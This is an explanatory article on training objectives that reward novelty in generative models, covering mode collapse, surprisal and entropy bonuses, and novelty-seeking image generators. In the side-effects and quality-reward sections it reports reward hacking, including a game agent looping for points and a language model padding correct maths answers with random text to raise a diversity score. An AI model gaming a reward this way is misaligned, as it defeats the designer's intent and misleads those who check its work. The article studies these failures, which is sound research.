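# Training objectives that reward departure from the data distribution and their side effects

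## What it means to reward departure from the data

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of examples to produce new text, images or other material. Most are trained until their outputs resemble the examples. Some training methods add an opposing incentive, rewarding the system for being unusual, surprising, varied or exploratory. Researchers have used such incentives on image generators, on agents that play games or control robots, and on language models, the systems behind chatbots. The incentive can increase variety, but it can also produce gibberish or behaviour that obtains the reward and achieves nothing else. The outcome depends largely on what is rewarded and how strongly.

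### Imitation, then reward

The *data distribution* is the set of probabilities with which different examples occur in the training material. A language model learns to match it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Training minimises the average of −log Q(x) over examples x from the data, where Q(x) is the probability the model gives to x (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Diversity in Language Models*). That average is smallest when Q equals the data distribution. Suppose the data contain many replies to "Name a pet", of which 50% are "dog", 40% are "cat" and 10% are "gecko". A model that matched this distribution perfectly would say "gecko" 10% of the time.

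Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with a score. The *policy* is the model or agent in training, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs or actions. The policy acts, a reward function returns a number, and an update makes better-scoring actions more likely and worse-scoring ones less likely. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup for a language model, in which the action is the next token, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the reward usually arrives once, at the end. A *quality reward* scores whether the output is good, correct or on task. An *outcome reward* is a quality reward that checks only the final answer. If a rater scores "dog" at 1 and the other pets at 0, the probability of "dog" rises, and nothing in that reward stops it from reaching 100%.

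So developers usually keep a *reference model*, a frozen copy from before the training stage in question. In the toy case it still answers 50/40/10. Say that reward has meanwhile moved the policy to 90% dog, 8% cat and 2% gecko. Two numbers describe the change:

- *Entropy* measures how evenly the policy π spreads its probability: H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y), summed over the possible outputs y. With logarithms to base 2 it has fallen from 1.36 bits to 0.54. A policy that always said "dog" would score zero.
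- The *KL penalty* (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is a cost that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the reference model π₀: KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)). Here it comes to 0.53 bits, before multiplying by whatever weight the developer has chosen. It is zero when the two agree.

An entropy bonus and a KL penalty are closely related. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the identity −KL(π‖π₀) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π₀(y), where π is the policy and π₀ is the reference model. A KL penalty therefore rewards the policy both for spreading out its probability and for favoring outputs that are likely under the reference model.

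### Why anyone pays for departure

A model that imitates its data perfectly produces rare outputs only as often as they appear in the data, which is little use to somebody who wants a rare one. Real models also tend to produce a narrower range of outputs than their data contain. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested small models on puzzles such as naming a new triangle of connected points in a network they had learned from examples. Models trained to predict one token at a time repeated more of their training set and gave fewer original answers than models trained to predict several tokens together.

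Image generators show a similar pull. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes how Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau linked an image generator to a captioning model, which described each picture so that the generator could make the next one from the caption. The pictures drifted to a few generic scenes, such as atmospheric cityscapes, even when the starting prompts varied. The drift persisted with added randomness and different models, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, and Hintze attributed it largely to what people choose to photograph. Because the loop compounds a small bias at every turn, the result is better evidence of the bias's direction than of its strength in a single picture.

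The larger complaint is that *post-training* narrows a model's outputs to a few typical ones, which researchers call *mode collapse*. Post-training covers the stages after the initial imitation of a huge corpus, when developers fine-tune the model on curated replies and then often apply reinforcement learning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested the open model Olmo 3 at each stage on 15 tasks, sampling 16 answers per prompt. The base model gave the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct answers, and the finished models gave about 1.8. On story prompts the figure fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet an automated judge chose the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time.

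Some of that loss of variety is welcome, because it comes from giving fewer wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct outputs, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% on a set of short programming problems.

There seem to be several causes. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) points to fine-tuning data that are much less varied than the original corpus. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that human raters also contribute, because they favour familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct replies, its raters tended to prefer the one to which a base model assigned the higher probability. If α is the strength of that preference and β is the weight of the KL penalty, then among equally good replies the optimal policy raises the reference model's probabilities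 to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them. When α equals β, the probabilities in the toy example are squared and rescaled, so "gecko" drops from 10% to about 2% even though it is as good an answer as the others.

The objective itself can cause mode collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues this for maximising average reward in general, and *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues it for reward with a KL penalty. With the penalty, the best policy gives each output y a probability proportional to π₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β), where π₀ is the reference model, R is the reward and β is the weight on the penalty. The odds of one output over another therefore grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds by about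 2.7; at β = 0.001, it multiplies them by a number with 44 digits. Outputs with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference model, however small β becomes.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses the same formula to argue that the penalty prevents collapse, since any output with nonzero probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability. This is true, but it doesn't rule out collapse in practice, because an output whose probability has forty zeros after the decimal point will effectively never be sampled.

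How much reinforcement learning reduces diversity in practice is less certain than the algebra suggests. In the Olmo 3 study, versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of its diversity on average, while fine-tuning on the reasoning traces of two teacher models removed 62%. The size of the problem is also disputed. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers involved a river. But time was among the least diverse of the twelve topics they tried, and nobody had collected human answers for comparison.

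Text that a language model rates as unlikely can still be good. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that what people write is usually not what a language model would rate as most likely.

Agents that learn by acting have a different need for novelty. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic trade-off. An agent that visits only a small part of its world makes poor decisions because it knows too little, while one that keeps exploring gives up reward it could have had now. The trade-off becomes severe when rewards are rare. In a game that rewards only opening a door, which takes twenty correct moves in a row with four choices at each, random play succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. Until then, every attempt scores zero and gives the agent no signal to learn from. Language models face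 the same difficulty with long chains of reasoning. If each step is 90% reliable, all fifty steps of a chain come out right about once in 200 tries. Rewarding the agent for reaching somewhere new gives it something to learn from before it first succeeds.

### Departure from what?

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that diversity is meaningful only relative to a chosen context. In a training objective, choosing the context means choosing what a *novelty bonus*, any term that rewards departure, compares the output with. There are four common comparisons.

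A training objective can give an image generator a bonus for producing pictures unlike those in its training set. Such a picture is like a dish that appears in none of the cookbooks a cook learned from.

An objective can measure departure against a reference model, a frozen earlier copy of the model being trained. It then gives a bonus to outputs that this copy would rarely have produced.

An objective can reward an agent for departing from **its own past experience**, for example with a bonus for visiting places it hasn't been. A place no longer counts as new once the agent has visited it. The agent can compute the bonus itself, for instance from how badly it predicted what it would see next. Researchers call this bonus an *intrinsic reward*, in contrast to the reward for the task.

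**Other outputs for the same prompt.** This kind of bonus compares an answer with the other answers the policy gave to the same prompt. An answer that closely resembles the others earns little of the bonus, however good it is.

An output can be new relative to the training data but repeat the model's other outputs, as when a model tells the same newly invented joke ten times. It can also differ from the other outputs but copy the training data, as when a model tells ten different well-known jokes. To catch both problems, Nagarajan and colleagues measure the share of all sampled outputs that make sense, do not appear in the training set and do not repeat one another.

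How difference is measured matters as much as the choice of comparison. Many methods turn each output into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that similar outputs lie close together, and reward distance. Others count distinct words. On story prompts, one Olmo 3 lineage rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on a measure of varied wording, while its variety of meaning, measured with embeddings, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A bonus for varied wording would have rewarded this change. Embeddings are also an imperfect measure of variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas still passed the similarity threshold that an earlier study had used as a sign of convergence, because both answered the same prompt.

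### The general objective

In words, the objectives examined here add up a quality reward and a weight times the novelty bonus, then subtract a KL penalty. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[R(x, y) + η·B(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

where x is the prompt or situation, y the output or behaviour, R the quality reward, B the novelty bonus and E an average over what the policy produces. The weights η and β set how much novelty pays and how much drifting from the reference model costs. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train language models on a reward of exactly this shape. Other methods drop a term: an agent that starts from nothing has no reference model, so β is zero, and some experiments on pure curiosity leave out R.

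The weight η sets how much quality one unit of novelty is worth. Suppose one poem has quality 0.8 and novelty 0.1, and another has quality 0.6 and novelty 0.9. Ignoring the KL penalty, the first poem scores higher when η is below 0.25, and the second scores higher when η is above it. The terms can also work against each other, most clearly when B rewards outputs that are unlikely under the reference model, because part of the KL penalty discourages those same outputs.

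A simpler way to widen outputs is to raise the *sampling temperature* t when using the model, without changing the model or its training objective. Sampling at temperature t raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to sum to 1. At t = 2, the collapsed pet policy goes from 90/8/2 to roughly 69/21/10, and "dog" is still the most likely answer. In real text, few tokens are acceptable at most positions, and the model gives thousands of others a little probability, so a higher temperature makes bad tokens more likely along with neglected good ones. Verine and colleagues show that coverage of the true distribution often rises a little with temperature and then falls. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (*Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, 2024) found that in stories, temperature correlated weakly with novelty and moderately with incoherence.

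In the *Verbalized Sampling* experiments, asking a model for several answers with their probabilities raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. But prompting works only if the model still responds to it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned models towards one side of cultural-value questions. As training continued, the models got worse at giving the other side's answer, even when explicitly instructed to. This is one reason to change the training itself.

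### Three side effects

*Incoherence* is output that no longer makes sense as language, as an image of its subject, or as purposeful behaviour. Examples include a paragraph of unrelated words, an image that is meant to show a cat but doesn't, and a robot that twitches aimlessly.

*Reward hacking* is scoring highly on the stated reward without doing what the designer wanted. Yang and colleagues give the classic example of a boat-racing game in which the agent earned points for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent learned to circle a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race.

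*Harmful outputs* are text, images or actions that could injure people or help someone injure them, such as abuse, working instructions for a weapon, or a robot arm swinging into a bystander. Amin and colleagues list unsafe actions among the drawbacks of random exploration, which can pick them repeatedly.

Incoherence, reward hacking and harmful output are distinct problems that can overlap. Yang and colleagues observe that when a bonus rewards improbable tokens, a model can inflate its score by writing incoherently. This is both incoherence and reward hacking. The boat was also a case of reward hacking, but its steering was purposeful. A harmful answer may be fluent, on task and typical of the data, so a check for nonsense or inflated scores will not catch it.

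## Why a reward for the unlikely drifts toward noise

The most direct way to reward departure from a reference model is to add a bonus for *surprisal*, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the reference model gives to output y. An output with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and less likely outputs have higher surprisal. A small bonus produces good answers to which the reference model gave low probability, but a larger one produces gibberish. This can happen even when the code and the quality reward are correct, because there are far more ways to write nonsense than sense.

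### The best policy under a surprisal bonus

Let p be the reference model, r the quality reward, b the weight on the KL penalty and w the weight on the bonus (π₀, R, β and η in the general objective). Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(y)] + w·E[−log p(y)] − b·KL(π‖p)

The identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* splits the KL penalty into an entropy term and a log p term. Collecting the log p terms gives

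E[r(y) + (b − w)·log p(y)] + b·H(π)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of the best policy without a bonus, and the same steps work here. The probabilities must sum to 1, so the proof adds a constant λ (a Lagrange multiplier) to enforce that. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

r(y) + (b − w)·log p(y) − b·log π(y) − b + λ = 0

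Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 − w/b) · exp(r(y)/b)

where ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1". With w = 0 this is the standard formula for reward with a KL penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat p in that formula as a prior belief about what text should look like and the reward as evidence that updates it. On that reading, a surprisal bonus weakens the prior.

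When w is below b, the exponent on p lies between 0 and 1, which flattens the distribution, so likely outputs keep a smaller lead over unlikely ones. When w equals b, the exponent is zero, and an output's probability under the reference model no longer affects the policy. When w exceeds b, the exponent is negative, so among outputs of equal quality, the policy gives the most probability to those the reference model rates least likely. When w is at or above b, a best policy exists only if outputs have a maximum length, since otherwise longer and stranger text could keep raising the score.

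### An entropy bonus flattens but never inverts

A developer can instead measure surprise against the policy in training. The average of −log π(y) is the policy's entropy, so this is an entropy bonus. If its weight is a, the total weight on entropy becomes a + b, the weight on log p stays at b, and the same steps give

π(y) ∝ p(y)^(b/(a+b)) · exp(r(y)/(a+b))

As a grows, the exponent on p shrinks towards zero but never reaches it while b is positive. An output earns a smaller entropy bonus once the policy produces it often, but a string of gibberish has the same surprisal under a frozen reference model however many times the policy produces it.

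Both formulas are special cases of a result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which puts separate weights on entropy and on log p. The paper describes the entropy bonus as a temperature that acts on whole outputs instead of single tokens. The bonus's drawback compared with the surprisal bonus is that it divides the reward by a + b instead of b, which shrinks differences in quality along with differences in plausibility.

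### Counting the nonsense

A toy example shows what flattening does. Suppose that for some prompt, 10 common good outputs share 90% of p, 1,000 rare good outputs share about 10%, and a billion nonsense outputs share the last 0.01%. Let r be the same for all of them, so only the exponent matters.

| Exponent on p | Surprisal weight w | Entropy weight a | Common good | Rare good | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
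| 1 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 0.8 | 0.2b | 0.25b | 68% | 30% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 0.3b | 0.43b | 44% | 37% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 0.4b | 0.67b | 11% | 18% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.5b | b | 1% | 3% | 96% |

As the exponent falls from 1, the share of rare good outputs nearly quadruples, peaks at about 38% near 0.71, and then collapses. Each cut of 0.1 doubles the odds of a rare good output against a common one, because a rare one is about 900 times less likely and 900^0.1 is about 2. The same cut multiplies the odds of nonsense against rare good outputs by about 8, because each nonsense output is another billion times less likely. Rare good outputs are a thousand times as common as nonsense at the start, so the first two cuts add little nonsense. After the fourth cut, nonsense is four times as common as rare good outputs.

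Whole-output flattening preserves the order of outputs from most to least likely, which Slocum and colleagues count as an advantage, but this doesn't prevent most samples from being nonsense. In the toy example, at an exponent of 0.5, each common good output is still almost a million times as likely as each nonsense one, yet 96% of samples are nonsense. At an exponent of zero, about one sample in a million makes sense.

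Nearly all possible text is nonsense. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 strings of ten tokens. Even if 100 tokens made sense at every position, only 10^20 of those strings would be sensible, or one in 10^27. Similarly, nearly every possible arrangement of pixels looks like static.

A rise and fall also occurs in practice. Slocum and colleagues trained language models with different amounts of flattening and gave them up to 128 attempts at each maths problem. On the hardest grade-school problems, a flattened model beat one given ordinary preference training by 10% at 128 attempts, though the unflattened model did best on easy ones. Harder problems tended to benefit from more flattening, but too much lowered performance. Human ratings of images from generators trained to be unusual can also rise and then fall.

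### Why the turn is sharp

In the toy example, raising w from 0.3b to 0.4b raises the probability of nonsense from 19% to 71%. A small change in the exponent has such a large effect because the exponent applies to very large probability ratios, which grow with the length of the text. If a text consists of ten passages, each an independent choice like the one in the table, the chance that all ten make sense is 99.9% at an exponent of 1, 83% at 0.8, about one in eight at 0.7, and about four in a million at 0.6.

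Sampling temperature gives a rough experimental check, since a temperature of t raises each token's probability to the power 1/t. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima, 2024) measured how strongly distant parts of generated text depended on one another at many temperatures. Below a temperature of about 1, the models tended to repeat themselves. Above it, they wrote incoherent strings such as "detached speeches tailor hello cellular networks early Symbol". *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (Sun and Haghighat, 2025) puts the change at about 1.2 for models ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) puts it between 0.7 and 1 for several models. At temperature 1, a model reproduces the probabilities it learned,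 so these results suggest that models start close to the point where their text becomes incoherent.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a phase transition in the physicist's sense, like ice melting. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024), which treats surprisal as the energy of a text, concludes that one of the changes it detected is better described as a gradual crossover. The same change appeared in a crude model that picks words by overall frequency and ignores their neighbours. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) reports that an artificial language can show one of the usual signatures of a phase transition without an apparent critical temperature. The distinction hardly matters when setting the weight of a bonus, because a steep crossover does the same damage.

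### What a quality reward changes

Now suppose a judge gives every good output a reward of 1 and every nonsense output 0. This multiplies the relative probability of each good output by exp(1/b), which is about 22,000 at b = 0.1. With a surprisal bonus at an exponent of 0.5, nonsense falls from 96% to 0.1% and rare good outputs rise to 77%, which is the intended effect. An entropy bonus with the same exponent halves the weight of the reward, so the factor is about 150 and nonsense still makes up 14%.

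Even with a perfect judge, a large enough bonus can make most outputs nonsense. At w = b, nonsense again makes up 98% of outputs, because it outnumbers sensible text by a million to one and the judge's reward offsets that by a factor of only 22,000. Limiting nonsense to half of the outputs would take a reward gap of 1.4 at w = b and 2.4 at w = 1.5b. The required gap also grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text, while many quality rewards have a fixed maximum.

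Small errors by the judge matter much more once p is flat. Suppose the judge mistakes one nonsense output in a thousand for a good one. At an exponent of 0.3, a perfect judge would hold nonsense to 8%, but this one lets it reach 66%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that without a KL penalty, training can exploit errors in a learned reward. The penalty favors likely outputs, and a surprisal bonus cancels part of that effect, or all of it when w = b.

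Some quality rewards do not penalise noise at all. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained models on maths problems with a bonus for answers that differ from one another. When the quality reward checked only the final answer, the model learned to answer correctly and then add random or irrelevant text, which raised its diversity score. Their bonus uses embeddings instead of surprisal, but the best policy again weights outputs by the exponential of reward plus bonus. A solution earns the same outcome reward with or without gibberish after it, so that reward cancels when the two versions are compared, and the bonus determines which is favoured. Chen and colleagues switched to a learned reward model for this reason.

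Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, trained a language model to write poems using a reward that combined surprisal under the original model with a quality term, which measures how easily the original model could guess the request from the poem. When the two terms were simply added, none of the poems contained noisy text, just as before training. Two other versions rescaled the terms, which gave surprisal more influence. On familiar kinds of request, 76% and 80% of their poems were free of noisy text, but on new kinds only 40% and 60% were. These two versions also copied much shorter passages from existing poems, so their originality was partly real.

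*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing the reward by the output's current probability instead of adding a bonus, so an output with zero reward gets nothing for being rare. This works only to the extent that nonsense receives zero reward, and a flawed output is still rewarded if the judge misses the flaw.

### Where real training departs from the formulas

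Both formulas assume that training finds the exact best policy. Korbak and colleagues note that a neural network may be unable to represent this policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in that case, a small KL weight pushes training towards narrow policies that score well, even if the formula's best policy is broad. A real model could therefore settle on one odd behaviour that earns the bonus instead of spreading over a billion kinds of noise.

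The algebra also assumes a fixed reference. If developers replace the reference with the latest policy after each round, and measure both bonus and penalty against the new copy, the exponents multiply. One round with a mild w = 0.1b gives an exponent of 0.9 and leaves nonsense at 0.1% in the toy example. After five such rounds, the exponent is 0.59 and nonsense is at 76%. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that differentiating the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities on text already sampled does not generally give the gradient of the KL penalty, so a training program can optimise something other than the stated objective.

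Finally, real training runs stop early. Slocum and colleagues trained models at settings equivalent to an exponent of about 0.09, where the toy example predicts almost pure nonsense. Quality declined, but most of the output still made sense, whereas raising the ordinary token temperature above about 1.5 gave incoherent strings. The output probably stayed mostly coherent because they trained on pairs of existing replies, so the model had little chance to learn that gibberish would score well. Methods that train on the model's own samples have more chances to find gibberish, but this can take many samples. If nonsense holds 0.01% of the probability, it appears about once in 10,000 samples, and a short run may never reward it. A longer run with the same weights can look stable for a while and then deteriorate, and some language-model runs with entropy bonuses do end in a sudden, sharp rise in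 entropy.

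## Image generators trained to be unusual

Image generators are a good place to study a novelty bonus because people can usually see when a picture no longer shows its subject. Training rewarded early systems for paintings that fit no known style, and later ones for images that a reference model would rarely produce. Both approaches have produced pictures that people rate as more novel. They have also produced blurry images that do not match the prompt and, in one case, a picture of "fruit" whose main subject was a human figure.

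### The Creative Adversarial Network

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. *CAN* (Elgammal, Liu and colleagues, 2017) argued that when a GAN is trained on paintings, its objective rewards only images that look like existing paintings. The paper changed the objective and named the result the Creative Adversarial Network, or CAN.

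Their discriminator learned from 75,753 paintings, dating from the fifteenth century to the twentieth, each with one of 25 style labels such as Baroque, Cubism or Pop Art. It estimated both whether an image was a real painting and which style it belonged to. The generator never saw a painting. It turned 100 random numbers into an image of 256 by 256 pixels and learned from two signals:

- The "art or not" signal rewarded images that the discriminator took for real paintings, as in an ordinary GAN.
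- The *style-ambiguity loss* penalised images that the discriminator could confidently assign to a style. (A loss is a penalty that training tries to minimise.)

The generator scored best when the discriminator classified its image as art but assigned equal probability to all 25 styles. In the general objective, the "art or not" signal corresponds to the quality reward and style ambiguity to the novelty bonus.

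CAN's design comes from a theory in psychology. Daniel Berlyne held that art affects people through *arousal*, meaning how alert or excited they are, and that novelty, surprise, complexity, ambiguity and puzzlement all raise it. People tend to prefer a moderate amount, because too little is boring and too much is unpleasant. Enjoyment therefore rises and then falls as an image becomes more stimulating, a pattern called the *Wundt curve*. Colin Martindale added that people get used to what they have seen, which pushes artists to make more stimulating work, but only by the smallest step that overcomes the boredom. In CAN, style ambiguity provides the step and the "art or not" signal is meant to keep it small. The theory doesn't predict where the curve peaks, so a designer has to find the peak by experiment.

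### Why cross-entropy instead of entropy

An obvious way to reward ambiguity is to maximise the entropy of the discriminator's style probabilities. Elgammal and colleagues instead minimised a cross-entropy, which measures how badly those probabilities match a target. Their target was uniform, giving each of the K styles a probability of 1/K. The loss treats each style as a yes-or-no question and adds up the mismatches:

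−Σₖ [(1/K)·log pₖ + (1 − 1/K)·log(1 − pₖ)]

where pₖ is the probability that the discriminator gives to style k. Entropy and cross-entropy agree about the ideal image. They differ in how they treat an image that plainly belongs to one style, as a case with only two styles shows. "Pull" in this table is the slope of each measure with respect to the gap between the discriminator's raw scores for the two styles, which determines how strongly training corrects the image.

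| Probability of the likelier style | Entropy | Pull from entropy | Cross-entropy | Pull from cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.20 | 2.41 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 0.06 | 0.05 | 4.62 | 0.98 |
| 99.99% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 9.21 | 1.00 |

Cross-entropy corrects the generator most strongly for its most derivative images, because the penalty grows without limit as the discriminator becomes certain. Entropy would provide almost no correction for those images.

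Unlike a surprisal bonus, the style-ambiguity bonus has a maximum. Once the discriminator rates every style as equally likely, the generator gains nothing by making the image stranger. But an image can be ambiguous without being novel. A grey rectangle or a field of static might be just as hard to assign to a style, and only the "art or not" signal discourages the generator from making one.

### Does it look human-made?

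Elgammal and colleagues compared CAN's images with those of a plain GAN, 25 Abstract Expressionist paintings and 25 works from the 2016 Art Basel fair. In the first study, 18 people recruited online saw one image at a time, decided whether an artist or a computer had made it, and rated how much they liked it from 1 to 5. In a second study, participants answered questions about liking, novelty, surprise, ambiguity and complexity before deciding whether the image was made by an artist or a computer.

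| Images | "Artist", first study | Liking, first study | "Artist", second study | Liking, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAN | 53% | 3.2 | 75% | 3.30 |
| Plain GAN | 35% | 2.8 | 65% | 3.23 |
| Abstract Expressionists | 85% | 3.3 | 85% | 3.38 |
| Art Basel 2016 | 41% | 2.8 | 48% | 2.95 |

The first comparison with the plain GAN was unfair because that GAN made images of only 64 by 64 pixels. The researchers enlarged them to the same size as CAN's, so they may have looked machine-made because they were coarse. When the second study used a GAN with the same resolution as CAN, the gap shrank from 18 points to 10, and the difference in liking almost disappeared. Raters found CAN's images slightly more novel than the GAN's (3.27 against 3.08) but slightly less surprising (3.13 against 3.21).

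The figures also depend heavily on the survey. Both studies used the same CAN images, but the share judged human-made rose from 53% in the first to 75% in the second. Elgammal and colleagues had expected the increase because they thought people would answer more thoughtfully after looking at an image for a while.

Being rated as human-made is weak evidence of creativity because, as Elgammal and colleagues point out, a system that copied human art perfectly would score even higher. In both studies, raters thought that most of the Art Basel works came from a computer, so they were judging whether an image matched their idea of human art. The researchers had also left out Art Basel works with clear figures or obvious brush strokes, which would have shown that a person made them. In a further study, 21 people rated CAN's images as more intentional, structured, communicative and inspiring than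 both sets of human paintings. The researchers leave open whether people simply prefer older styles, and whether that would mean the images are "not that creative". The results do support the claim that CAN's images were coherent enough to pass as abstract art, a level of quality that a novelty bonus could easily have destroyed.

The best test of the bonus compared CAN with a variant that lacked the style-ambiguity loss. The variant's discriminator still learned the 25 styles, but its generator only had to make images that passed for real paintings. The variant produced recognisable portraits, landscapes and religious scenes, while CAN's images were mostly abstract. Art history students shown random pairs, with one image from each system, chose CAN's image as more novel 59.47% of the time and as more appealing 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The bonus therefore seems to have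 made the images modestly more novel without making them less appealing. But some of the preference may have nothing to do with style, because the students may have been choosing between a plausible abstract and a badly drawn portrait.

### Style ambiguity without an art critic

By 2024, diffusion models had largely replaced GANs. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image remains. *Using Multimodal Foundation Models and Clustering for Improved Style Ambiguity Loss* (Baker, 2024) applied the style-ambiguity bonus to the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 2 through reinforcement learning. Each noise-removal step counted as an action, and the finished image earned a reward only for being hard to assign to a style. The reward had no "art or not" signal and no term for matching the prompt.

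Baker tried four ways of measuring ambiguity. One used the style classifier from a CAN. Another compared the picture with 27 style names using CLIP, a model trained on about 400 million captioned images to give matching images and text similar embeddings. The last two grouped embeddings into clusters, one using paintings and the other style names, and measured how evenly an image lay between the clusters. Two automatic predictors of human taste scored the results, which depended on image size. At 512 by 512 pixels, both clustering methods beat the CAN classifier on both predictors. At 256 and 64 pixels, the CAN classifier did best on both, and at 128 it did best on one. The comparison leaves out the original Stable Diffusion 2, so it can't show whether the bonus made its pictures better or worse.

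Baker (2024), in *Style Ambiguity Loss Using CLIP*, added a reward for matching the prompt and trained six versions. Three of them still produced blurry, abstract patterns that didn't match the prompt. People in a user study gave one of those three the highest likeability rating of any version, 3.38 out of 5, but it ranked last on an automatic score that takes the prompt into account. Participants rated how likeable, novel, surprising, ambiguous and complex each image was, but not whether it matched the prompt. A version that used clusters of paintings received the highest novelty rating, 3.33, compared with 2.73 for the CAN classifier trained on the same paintings. Each rating is based on only five images per version.

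### Paying for low probability

Style ambiguity requires a list of styles to avoid. *ConceptLab* (Richardson, Goldberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea from styles to objects. To invent a new pet, the method trained a made-up word so that its images resembled "pet" but not "cat" or "dog". Every 250 steps, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, named the pet in the image, and that name joined the list of things to avoid. Too little weight on resembling a pet produced images of something else entirely, and too much produced ordinary pets. The method also needs a category with familiar kinds, such as cats and dogs for pets, which chairs and aliens don't obviously have.

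*Creative Image Generation with Diffusion Models* (Song and Elgammal, 2026) replaces the list with a direct penalty on probability. Ahmed Elgammal was also the first author of the CAN paper. The method uses Kandinsky 2.1, a two-stage image generator. A network called the prior turns the prompt into a CLIP embedding of 768 numbers, and a decoder turns the embedding into a picture.

Before training, Song and Elgammal had the prior produce 5,000 embeddings for a prompt such as a photo of a vehicle, which took less than a minute. They compressed each one to 50 numbers, which kept over 95% of the variation, and fitted a multivariate Gaussian, the many-dimensional form of a bell curve. This gives a density G(e) for any compressed embedding e. It is high for ordinary vehicles and low for odd ones. Training then minimises log G(e), which amounts to a surprisal bonus with the untrained prior as the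 reference model. For a Gaussian centred on zero with covariance matrix Σ,

−log G(e) = ½·eᵀΣ⁻¹e + constant

so the bonus is half the squared distance from the centre, measured in standard deviations. In 50 dimensions, an ordinary sample has a squared distance of about 50. An embedding twice as far out has a squared distance of about 200, which cuts its density by a factor of more than 10³².

Unlike style ambiguity, this bonus has no upper limit, and its slope grows with distance, so the incentive to change an image further increases as the image becomes stranger. Measuring distance in standard deviations also allows shortcuts, because a small change to a feature that hardly varies among ordinary samples raises the bonus as much as a large change to one that varies widely.

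Training adjusts the embedding of one word in the prompt, along with a small set of weights added to the prior, for up to 1,000 steps. Unusual images appeared within the first 50 steps, in less than two minutes. When Song and Elgammal adjusted the image embedding directly instead, the picture quickly degraded because the embedding was no longer restricted to those the prior could produce.

### Keeping the subject in the picture

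The *anchor loss* is one of two limits that keep the image on its subject. It equals 1 minus the cosine similarity (how closely two embeddings point the same way) between the image's embedding and the original prompt's, so it rises as the image drifts away from "a photo of a vehicle".

Adding the two losses didn't work well. The low-probability loss had far larger gradients, so it pushed images outwards faster than the anchor loss could pull them back, and the best weighting varied by subject. Song and Elgammal therefore alternated between the losses. Training uses only the low-probability loss while the anchor loss is below a threshold. When the anchor loss rises above the threshold, training switches to the anchor loss alone and keeps the same random seed until the image is back within the limit. This works as a *quality gate*, a rule that gives the novelty bonus only to outputs above a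 quality threshold. It removes the need to choose the weight η for each subject, but still requires choosing a threshold.

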